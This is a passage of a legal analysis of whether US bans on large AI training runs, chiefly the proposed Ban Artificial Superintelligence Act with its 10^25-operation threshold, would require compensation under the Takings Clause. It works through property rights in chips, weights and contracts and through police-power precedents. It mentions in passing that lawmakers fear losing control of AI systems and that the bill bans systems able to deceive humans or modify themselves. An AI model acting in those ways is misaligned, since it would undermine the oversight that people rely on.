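# Bans on large AI training runs under the Takings Clause and the police power

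## What a training ban would forbid and what the Takings Clause requires

A ban on large AI training runs is a law that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Members of Congress have proposed such a law, mainly because they fear that developers will lose control of more capable systems. Under a ban, companies would still own their chips and data centers, but they could no longer use many of them for the purpose they bought them for. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and it sometimes requires the government to pay for this kind of loss.

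No court has ruled on a training ban, and AI companies have only begun to raise the Takings Clause against other rules. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a California law that makes developers publish high-level information about their training data, arguing that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) reports that a federal court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secret, and that the case went to appeal. Because the ruling was based on xAI's limited factual showing, it offers little guidance on a law that stops training altogether.

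### What 10^25 operations means

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in data, measures how far off the model's predictions are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the model has processed trillions of fragments of text. "Compute" means the arithmetic this takes, counted in single operations such as one multiplication or one addition. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The same chips can generally do both training and inference, so a ban on training would not by itself make them useless.

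A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six are for making the prediction and about four are for working out the correction. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 by 1.56 × 10^13 gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the leading bill.

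Turning operations into time requires a chip speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the number format that developers then used, and a well-run training job gets around 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. The sum is then:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours.

On 10,000 chips, the run would take about 29 days. The same arithmetic gives 26 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, reasonably close to the roughly 31 million Meta reported. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is roughly twice as fast per chip and would cut the 29 days to about two weeks. On 200,000 of the older chips, a number xAI had assembled at one site by 2025, the run would take a day and a half.

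The threshold is therefore far below the computation used to train the largest recent models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 two years later, fifty times the threshold. Leading developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, so it is uncertain how far those models exceed it. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a higher threshold, covering systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the summary on Congress Docket. The difference matters for compensation because a lower threshold idles more equipment and affects companies well behind the leaders.

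### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most developed proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The part closest to a training cap is a pause on "advanced" systems. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a number that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of data.) A company could apparently keep selling access to an advanced model it had already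 released, but it could not improve the model.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and win approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). On these accounts the pause has no fixed end date, and its length would depend on how fast Congress funded the department and how fast the department wrote its rules, which neither the sponsors nor the developers could predict with much confidence.

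The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, is permanent. The sponsors changed its scope during September. The first version, in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

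Another prohibition may matter more to companies today. The bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. They include the capacity to automate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment covers use inside the company that built it. Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this would outlaw models already in use, since the sponsors' own press release describes current AI as able to automate research and hack into computers. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The two readings are compatible,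 since weaker chatbots might pass while the most valuable models failed. On Schlangen's reading, a developer would lose finished products as well as future ones.

To enforce the law, the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the corporate charter. Most of these penalties have little to do with takings, because they fall on people who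 break the law. The typical takings claimant would be a developer that stopped training when the law required it and then sought compensation for its losses.

Neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor press coverage of the bill mentions compensation for such a developer. A summary that short could easily leave out a payment clause, so its omission of one is weak evidence that the bill has none. Even if the bill has no such clause, that would not prevent a constitutional claim.

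After the elections of November 3, 2026, the Senate version, S. 5493, was still in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, was still in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass the measure first. Prospects for a successor have improved. The sponsors had called the bill a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats then won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those margins still fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, and President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny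 bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems design and build better ones. Such a law might not use a compute threshold.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes safety, labor and environmental laws and expressly ends the moratorium. It has no compensation clause. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

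### Four forms of restriction

People often use "an AI ban" to mean several measures that affect property quite differently. The Sanders–Casar bill alone contains several of these measures, and a court could uphold one without payment but require payment for another.

A cap on future runs is the mildest form of ban. The developer keeps its chips, buildings and finished models, and it may still train smaller models and sell inference. It loses one use of its equipment, perhaps the most profitable one, and whatever it had spent on a run that it can no longer complete.

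A temporary pause imposes the same loss for a limited time, but chips age quickly, and an eighteen-month pause could take up much of the period in which a given chip is worth using for frontier training. Nobody can measure the loss from an open-ended pause until it ends. The Sanders–Casar pause also covers modification and fine-tuning, so unlike a simple cap on new runs, it would restrict what owners do with existing models.

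A ban on possession goes further because the owner cannot keep the property and use it in another way. A company that holds the weights of a forbidden model cannot run them, license them to an American customer or store them until the law changes. It can still use its chips for other work. The precursor provision bans possession, which is why Schlangen's reading of it has large consequences for existing models.

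An order to surrender or destroy property targets a particular object. Surrender looks most like what people ordinarily mean by taking, because it gives the property to the government, whereas destruction leaves nobody with it. In June 2026, Sanders introduced separate legislation for a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argued that making companies hand over stock is plainly a taking whatever Congress calls it, since the government could otherwise seize a house and call the seizure an in-kind tax. The post also conceded that Sanders might avoid the Takings Clause by using regulatory pressure instead of outright confiscation. A training cap is regulatory, because the government acquires nothing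 and tells the owner what not to do.

### The Takings Clause and the police power

The Takings Clause, the last part of the Fifth Amendment, reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The government may take property under the clause, but it must pay the owner. When a state builds a highway across a farm, the farmer generally cannot stop the road, but the state must pay the farmer the value of the land.

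A developer would claim that a training cap is a regulatory taking, a rule that leaves property with its owner but burdens it so heavily that the Constitution requires payment. The Supreme Court gave the usual justification for requiring payment in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), where it said that the Takings Clause keeps the government from making a few people carry burdens that, in fairness, the public as a whole should carry. Developers could argue that if a pause protects everyone from catastrophe, a handful of companies and their investors shouldn't have to cover the cost. The government would reply that nearly every law costs somebody money, and that owners have always held property subject to rules against using it dangerously. Both arguments have some merit, and much of takings law concerns when each should prevail.

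In reply, the government invokes the police power, a state's general authority to protect health, safety and morals through measures such as building codes, quarantines and liquor laws. A state that capped training runs would rely on this power, but the Takings Clause would still apply because the Fourteenth Amendment extends the clause to the states.

Congress has no general police power. It can act only through the powers that the Constitution lists, and a federal training ban would rest mainly on the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. That power looks sufficient, because developers buy chips from abroad, raise money nationally and sell their models in every state. Commercial AI development is a much easier case than *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even marijuana that people grew at home for their own medical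 use, because the combined effect of such growing could affect the national market.

Even if the commerce power allows Congress to pass the ban, a taking would still require compensation, because the Fifth Amendment limits every power Congress has. Congress lacks a general police power, but it can still defend the ban on safety grounds. In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), a case about wartime prohibition, the Supreme Court reasoned that a valid federal law may affect property in the same ways as a state's police-power law. Courts therefore apply precedents about state laws to federal ones. Musser notes that states have traditionally had more leeway over property when they act to protect public health, and suggests that some AI safety rules might receive similar leeway. Musser was writing about disclosure rules, and no court has yet applied the point to a limit on training.

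A judge hearing a developer's takings claim against a training ban would first ask what the developer lost and whether it counts as private property. Chips and buildings do, but model weights and the opportunity to run a larger computation are harder to classify. The judge would then ask whether the ban merely stops a harmful use, because under the rule traced to *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the government may forbid a harmful use of property without compensating the owner. Evidence that large training runs are dangerous would therefore be relevant to the second question.

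If that did not end the case, the judge would ask whether the law goes "too far", a phrase from *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). Courts now usually apply the Penn Central test, which weighs a rule's economic impact, its interference with investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. An owner can avoid that weighing by proving a per se taking, which is a taking that fits a set category, such as a physical seizure or the loss of all economic use of land. Courts generally consider these categories first when the facts raise them, and a developer ordered to hand over or erase a model would certainly plead them first. The court would consider a remedy only if the developer won on one of these grounds, and the remedy is normally money and seldom an order blocking the ban.

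## What a developer owns that a ban could take

A takings claim fails if what the claimant lost was not legally its property. The Constitution does not define property, so courts look to existing law, mostly state law, to decide what an owner had. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large takings claims against the United States, decides this question before considering whether the government took anything. A developer facing a training ban would have little trouble showing a property right in its land and machines, but much more trouble showing one in what it probably values most, the chance to train a better model and sell it.

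Courts have rarely had to apply takings law to a banned technology. In *TakeTok*, a law review comment on the forced sale of TikTok, Marien notes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on intangible assets, and that earlier challenges to export bans on software relied on free speech and due process instead of the Takings Clause. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe three kinds of legal challenge that limits on AI development might provoke, but do not include takings. The closest precedents therefore concern other goods, such as pesticides, steel and fish.

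### Land, buildings and chips

Land and buildings are the clearest case of private property. A cap on future training runs would leave the owner of a data center free to occupy it, sell it, rent it out or use it for inference. But the site might lose value. Large training runs need a very fast network linking tens of thousands of chips, and inference mostly does not, so an owner who paid for that network could not recover its full cost from other customers.

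The Takings Clause covers personal property such as chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it appropriates personal property, just as it must for land. A ban on large training runs would forbid only one use of the chips, so a developer would have to show that losing that use amounts to a taking.

Many developers also rent much of their computing power. A lease is property, and in *United States v. General Motors* (1945) the Supreme Court required the government to compensate a tenant after the Army took over part of a leased warehouse. But a typical cloud contract gives the customer a service, not possession of particular machines. A developer that trains on someone else's chips would probably have to rely on its contract rights, which are harder to turn into a takings claim.

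### Model weights and secret training methods

Developers would most likely claim their model weights as trade secrets, because other kinds of intellectual property fit them badly. As Musser explains, copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. A patent requires an invention specific enough to describe in an application, which excludes abstract ideas. Even a valid patent may not help, since the Federal Circuit held in 2006 that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes.

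Trade secret law requires less. In California, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. Weights that a company guards on its own servers fit that description well, as do its methods for mixing data and its knowledge of how to keep a large run stable. Published weights do not qualify, so Meta could not now claim the weights of Llama 3.1 as a secret, because it released them for anyone to download.

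In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. To sell a pesticide, a company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its safety, and Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing such data. Congress then let the EPA disclose some of this data to the public and use one company's data to judge a competitor's application. The Court found that Monsanto's data was property under Missouri law. It noted that owners can sell trade secrets, license them and place them in trust, much as they can with physical goods.

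Whether the government had taken that property depended on when Monsanto submitted it. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as a trade secret, so using or disclosing that data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking of data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when Monsanto chose to submit data under a law that specified what the agency might do with it.

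*Monsanto* would help a developer prove that its weights are property, but it would help much less in proving that a training cap takes them. The Court reasoned that a trade secret consists mainly in the power to keep others out. Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure, but the Court considered this irrelevant because the competitive advantage would be gone. A training cap, by contrast, would leave the developer's secrets undisclosed but stop it from using some of what it knows. Its methods for very large runs would go unused, and they would lose value if researchers abroad discovered them independently.

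The case would apply more directly to the Sanders–Casar bill's requirement that companies submit their plans before development. If the statute promised confidentiality and the department later published the plans, the developer would be close to Monsanto's position between 1972 and 1978. Musser suggests that legislators could reduce this risk by not promising secrecy. Some scholars object that the government cannot make a company give up its property as a condition of a license.

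An unfinished run leaves the developer with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developer could claim these as trade secrets too, but the money already spent on electricity and chip time is not separate property. The checkpoints might be unusable under the pause. A run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would pass 10^25 operations after 2 percent of its computation, and the bill would then forbid further training or release. In many states, a builder who spends heavily in reliance on a valid permit gains a right to finish the building. Developers currently need no permit to train a model, so they have none on which to base a similar argument.

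### xAI's suit over training data

xAI has tried to apply *Monsanto* to AI in its suit against AB 2013, the California law on disclosure of training data. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It argued that forced publication is a per se taking because it destroys the right to exclude others. As a fallback, it argued that the law fails the Penn Central test, partly because xAI began investing in early 2023, before the bill existed.

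Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026, finding xAI's description of its secrets too general. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found the claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had pleaded it, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI can still present more specific evidence as the case continues. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that xAI would also have to explain why compliance would hurt it more than its competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already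 posted disclosures by January.

On appeal, xAI has argued that disclosure destroys its property, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reported Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

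The drug-price decision, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), is a serious obstacle to xAI's main theory. The Ninth Circuit analyzed Oregon's disclosure rule as a possible regulatory taking rather than a per se taking, and rejected the claim. Oregon's trade secret law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest, so manufacturers had less reason to expect absolute secrecy. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), argued in its Supreme Court petition that this reasoning would prevent manufacturers from ever bringing such a claim.

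Even a victory for xAI would be of limited help to a developer challenging a training ban. xAI argues in its motion that disclosure would cause serious harm even if it could still train on the data, because competitors would gain access to it. A developer under a training cap would instead complain that the cap limits how it can train on its data, even though the data remains secret.

### Contracts and suppliers

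The Supreme Court held in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that contracts are also property. Developers often sign long contracts for cloud capacity and electricity. A training cap would not cancel them, so a developer might have to keep paying for capacity it could no longer use as planned. Contract law sometimes excuses a party when a new law defeats the whole purpose of a deal, but a cloud host could reply that its chips still work for inference.

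The government would answer a claim over such contracts with *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire production for the following year and told the company not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia sued over its lost profit. The Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had taken only the steel, and that Omnia's loss was a consequence of that taking. If every such consequence required payment, the Court reasoned, the government would owe money to countless people whose contracts suffered from a war, a tariff or an embargo.

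*Omnia* especially weakens suppliers' claims. After a ban, a chip maker could still make and sell its products, but demand for them would fall. A power company that had expected to supply a new training site would be in much the same position. Neither would have a good takings claim merely because the law stopped a customer from buying.

Cloud hosts are in a better position because they own chips. A host could not recover for lost customers under *Omnia*, but a ban that applies to everyone would also stop the host from using its own machines for large runs. It could therefore base its claim on the hardware, as a developer that owns its chips could.

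The Federal Circuit described a limit on *Omnia* in *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), where car dealers claimed that the government had made General Motors and Chrysler end their franchises as a condition of the 2009 bailouts. The court said that *Omnia* does not protect the government when it targets the contract itself, although the dealers had not adequately alleged an economic loss. A law that expressly voided contracts for large training runs would be easier to challenge on this ground than one that only banned the runs.

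### Profits and the freedom to do business

For most developers, the largest loss would be the money they expected to make from future models. It would also be one of their weakest claims. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a case about due process, the Supreme Court said that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property but that the activity of doing business and making a profit is not. Goodwill is the value of a company's reputation and customer relationships beyond its physical assets.

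Courts seldom award money for goodwill unless the government takes over the business itself. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army ran a private laundry during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could recover for its lost customer routes. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took land from a family that grew and canned corn there, and the Court denied compensation for the business that closed as a result. A training cap would resemble *Mitchell* on this point, because the government would not be taking over any AI company.

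*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is the leading case against claims for lost profits. Federal rules forbade the sale of eagle feathers, including those acquired lawfully before the ban. Traders in Native American artifacts argued that the rules took their property. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the traders could still keep the feathers, give them away, leave them to heirs or charge people to see them. It described property as a bundle of rights and held that losing one of them is not necessarily a taking. It added that a loss of future profits, without any physical restriction on the property, is a "slender reed" for a takings claim, partly because courts are poor at predicting profits.

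A developer under a training cap would keep more than the traders did, since it could still sell its chips. Its profits would also be hard to predict, because they would depend on a model that nobody had trained yet.

*American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004) is perhaps closer to the facts of a training ban. The company spent about $40 million fitting out a 369-foot trawler to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic, and obtained the required federal permits. Congress then canceled the permits and barred vessels of that size from the fishery, a restriction aimed at this one ship. The trial court awarded the company more than $37 million. The Federal Circuit reversed, reasoning that federal law had put fishing in those waters under government control since 1976, so owning a boat did not include a right to fish there. The company still owned the ship and could sell it or use it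 elsewhere.

Like the trawler's owner, a developer with idle chips would have bought expensive equipment for a particular purpose and would still own it after Congress prohibited that purpose. The trawler's owner even had an official permit, which AI developers do not have. If a court thought that training large models was like fishing in federal waters, the developer would lose before the court considered how much the ban had cost it.

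### The right to use one's own chips

The developer's best reply is that it claims a right to use the chips it bought, which is part of owning them, not a right to profits or to a market. In *General Motors*, the Supreme Court described property as a group of rights that includes the rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing. A training cap directly restricts use, unlike the rules in *Andrus*, which restricted only sales.

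This reply works fairly well against *American Pelagic*. The company never owned the fish, and Congress had claimed authority over the fishery two decades before the company bought its ship. A developer runs its chips on its own premises with electricity it has paid for, and no federal law has made large computations a public resource. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), when it said that the right to build on one's own land is not a government benefit, even if the owner needs a permit.

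The government's better argument relies on the other half of *Andrus*, because the one use a cap forbids is a small part of what an owner can do with a chip. This argument accepts that the chips are property and disputes only whether the cap takes them. The government could also argue that owners cannot regard advanced chips as ordinary goods because their export is already controlled, but those controls limit who may receive a chip abroad without restricting what an American owner may compute at home.

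The reply would be considerably weaker for chips bought after Congress creates a licensing system than for chips a company already owned. Under a charter system like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, a new buyer would know that large runs required approval, much as Monsanto knew after 1978 what the EPA could do with its data. Mark and Scher advise regulators to spell out what "entitlement" a lab has to develop models and when it begins.

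## Bans on harmful uses: Mugler v. Kansas and the cases that follow it

To be entitled to compensation, a developer would have to prove more than that its chips are property. American governments have always banned some uses of property because they endanger other people, and courts have usually refused to make governments compensate owners for the resulting losses. A government defending a training ban would probably cite these rulings first, because if they still apply in full, the size of the developer's loss hardly matters.

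### A brewery in Kansas

Peter Mugler, an immigrant who had lived in Kansas since 1872, built a brewery in Salina for $10,000 in 1877, when making beer there was legal. In November 1880, Kansas voters amended the state constitution to prohibit making or selling alcoholic drinks except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The legislature passed an act to enforce the amendment from May 1, 1881. Mugler kept brewing without a permit, and the state convicted him once for making beer and once for selling it, fining him $100 each time.

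Mugler and the state agreed that the brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose, so the ban destroyed at least three-quarters of its value. Mugler argued that Kansas had taken his property without compensation and had therefore deprived him of it without due process of law. He had to rely on due process because before 1897 the Supreme Court did not require states to pay for property they took.

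He had some reason to expect to win. A year earlier, in *State v. Walruff and Others* (1886), the federal circuit court in Kansas had heard the case of a brewery in Lawrence that was worth $50,000 for making beer and at most $5,000 for any other use. According to Oxford University Press' *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, Judge David Brewer held that a state could not prohibit a lawful business without paying its owner. A Kansas state judge objected that, on this view, a state that had neglected to ban gambling houses would have to buy them, along with their furniture and goodwill, before it could close them.

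In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Brewer's view. Justice John Marshall Harlan first considered whether Kansas could ban beer at all. He wrote that judges could not ignore what everyone knew about the dangers of drink, or the statistics linking it to crime and poverty. Given those dangers, the legislature had the authority to decide whether a complete ban was necessary. It could even forbid people to brew beer for their own use, because an exception might defeat the ban.

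Harlan then turned to compensation. Mugler relied on *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Co.*, where the Court had held that flooding land by damming a river could be a taking. Harlan replied that the flooding case concerned eminent domain, the government's power to acquire property for public use, whereas Kansas was using its police power to stop Mugler from brewing and did not want the brewery for itself. All owners, Harlan wrote, hold their property under an implied obligation not to use it in a way that injures the community. He reasoned that a law enforcing this obligation is not a taking "in any just sense", because the owner may still sell the property and use it for any lawful purpose.

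Brewing was lawful when Mugler built the brewery, but this did not help his claim, because Kansas had never promised to keep its liquor laws unchanged. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that bought chips while large training runs were legal.

The rule had limits even in 1887. Harlan said that courts should not accept a law just because the legislature labels it a safety measure. The law must have a real connection to health, morals or safety, and it fails if its true object is to deprive an owner of property. Justice Stephen Field accepted Mugler's convictions but dissented in a companion case, in which Kansas sued to shut down another brewery as a public nuisance. The statute directed officers to destroy the bottles, screens and other property used in keeping the nuisance, and Field objected that this applied even to items that could serve some other business. His objection would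 matter more to a company ordered to erase a model than to one told to stop training.

### A brickyard, some cedars and a gravel pit

Mugler opened his business before Kansas banned it, but not before the people the ban protected were there. J. C. Hadacheck had a better claim to have come first. In 1902, he bought about eight acres of clay land outside Los Angeles and set up a brickyard. The city then grew, annexed the area and made brickmaking a crime within a district of about three square miles. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1915) upheld his conviction.

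Hadacheck said that the land was worth about $800,000 for brickmaking and no more than $60,000 for anything else, and the city did not specifically dispute either number. Those values, recorded in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, give a loss of 92.5 percent, although a federal court in New Jersey put it at 87.5 percent in 2021. The city produced sworn statements that smoke, soot and dust from the kilns had made neighbors ill. Hadacheck answered that nobody had complained in seven years and that few people lived in the district.

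The Court accepted the California court's view of this evidence and gave the city the benefit of the doubt. It acknowledged that a milder measure than a ban might have solved the problem, but said it had no way to determine that. Hadacheck had been there first, but the Court reasoned that a city could never grow beyond its original condition if an existing business could block new rules.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Los Angeles could also have banned Hadacheck from digging up his clay. The ordinance stopped him only from making bricks on his land, so he could still take the clay elsewhere, although he said that the cost of moving it would be prohibitive. The California Supreme Court had already struck down a ban on quarrying in part of San Francisco because it deprived landowners of their right to extract the stone. A developer might argue that a nationwide cap is harsher than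 the Los Angeles ordinance because it leaves no other place in the country to train, although Kansas had likewise left Mugler no other place in the state to brew.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) extended the rule to owners who were not running a business or doing anything else to their neighbors. They had ornamental red cedars on their land in Virginia. Cedar rust, a fungus that lives alternately on cedars and apple trees, ruins apples without reducing the value of cedars. The only practical way to control it was to cut down every susceptible cedar within two miles of an orchard, so Virginia law let the state entomologist order owners to do so. The owners received $100 toward the cost of removal and could keep the wood, but they got nothing for the standing trees or for the fall in the value of their land. The Court did not give a figure for that loss or say whether the cedars or the orchards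 came first, though red cedars are native to Virginia.

Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property. If the state had done nothing, it would in effect have chosen the cedars and let the orchards suffer. It could choose the apples, because many millions of dollars and a large share of local jobs depended on them. Stone thought the Court didn't need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, because the state's policy was not unreasonable. The official summary of *Miller v. Schoene* describes preferring the public interest, even to the point of destroying private property, as a distinguishing feature of every use of the police power.

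Stone's point about inaction has troubled scholars ever since, because if a state's decision to leave two neighbors alone counts as a choice between them, it is hard to call any loss purely private. Fischel (2004) reports in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* that many scholars have claimed the case marked the end of the distinction between public and private.

By the time of *Goldblatt v. Hempstead* (1962), the Court was less sure of the rule, though the owner lost again. A company had mined sand and gravel on a 38-acre site on Long Island since 1927, and its pit had become a 20-acre lake averaging 25 feet deep. The town of Hempstead grew up around the site until there were more than 2,200 homes and four schools, with a total of 4,500 pupils, within 3,500 feet. In 1958, the town banned digging below the water table, which ended the mining.

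The town defended the ban as a safety measure but offered little evidence. Someone had burrowed under the fence, so children could perhaps reach the water, but there was no evidence that a deeper lake would be more dangerous than the existing one. The owner's case was also weak, because the owner had not shown what the ban would cost. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because the owner had the burden of proving it unreasonable.

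*Goldblatt* is often cited for repeating *Mugler*'s language, but the Court also said, citing *Pennsylvania Coal*, that a regulation could be onerous enough to require payment. To assess the ban, it said, a judge would need to know how serious the danger was, whether a less drastic step would work and how much the owner would lose. Under *Mugler*, the owner's loss had been irrelevant once the state had a genuine safety purpose. A developer with good records of its losses could use *Goldblatt* to argue that courts must weigh the danger and the loss together.

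### Wartime prohibition

All four of those laws came from states or cities. The closest federal precedents date from the end of the First World War, when Congress banned alcohol nationally before the Eighteenth Amendment took effect.

The War-Time Prohibition Act became law on November 21, 1918, ten days after the armistice. It banned the sale of liquor for drinking in the United States from the end of June 1919 until the armed forces had demobilized. A Kentucky distiller with whiskey still in its warehouse argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919) that Congress had taken its property. Justice Louis Brandeis answered that the government had not appropriated the whiskey. The Act gave owners seven months and nine days to sell their liquor without federal restriction, and even afterward they could export it or sell it for purposes other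 than drinking. Brandeis considered this much milder than what Kansas had done to Mugler.

The grace period was probably worth a good deal to the industry. According to figures in Brandeis's footnotes, the stock of spirits in bonded warehouses, where distillers kept liquor before paying tax on it, fell from about 159 million gallons in June 1918 to 72 million a year later. Some of that decline had other causes, including dealers' purchases to avoid a tax increase.

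The distiller also argued that the ban was no longer justified because the emergency had passed. Brandeis assumed that a valid law could become invalid when circumstances changed, but he said a court would need a clear case to overrule Congress on whether they had. An AI company that thought a pause had outlasted the danger could make the same argument, and courts would probably be similarly reluctant to accept it.

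Congress does not have to give owners time to sell, though *Hamilton* might suggest that it does. In *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), decided three weeks after *Hamilton*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban that took effect immediately. Congress had extended the wartime ban in October 1919 to beer with 0.5 percent alcohol or more. The brewer Jacob Ruppert had a large stock of such beer and, according to the Court's account of the complaint, pleaded that it was not in fact intoxicating. The Court held that this did not matter, because Congress could ban weaker drinks that were hard to separate from intoxicating ones to make the ban on intoxicating drinks effective. The immediate effect was harsh but not arbitrary, and it was not a taking of the beer that Ruppert already had.

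Ruppert's lawyers had pointed out that the Eighteenth Amendment gave the liquor industry a year to wind down, which they described as practically a substitute for compensation. The Court's decision implies that owners may receive neither a wind-down period nor compensation.

*Ruppert* is very useful to a government defending a numerical threshold. A ban on training above 10^25 operations would almost certainly catch some harmless runs, as the 0.5 percent limit caught harmless beer, and the government could say that it can only enforce a clear line. But the government won *Ruppert* by a single vote, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Deals Death Blow to Hopes of Wets*. Congress was also using its war powers, and courts give it unusual latitude when it does. Even though *Hamilton* put the federal ban on the same footing as a state's, a court could decide that an AI ban under the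 commerce power deserves less deference.

### What the rule would mean at full strength

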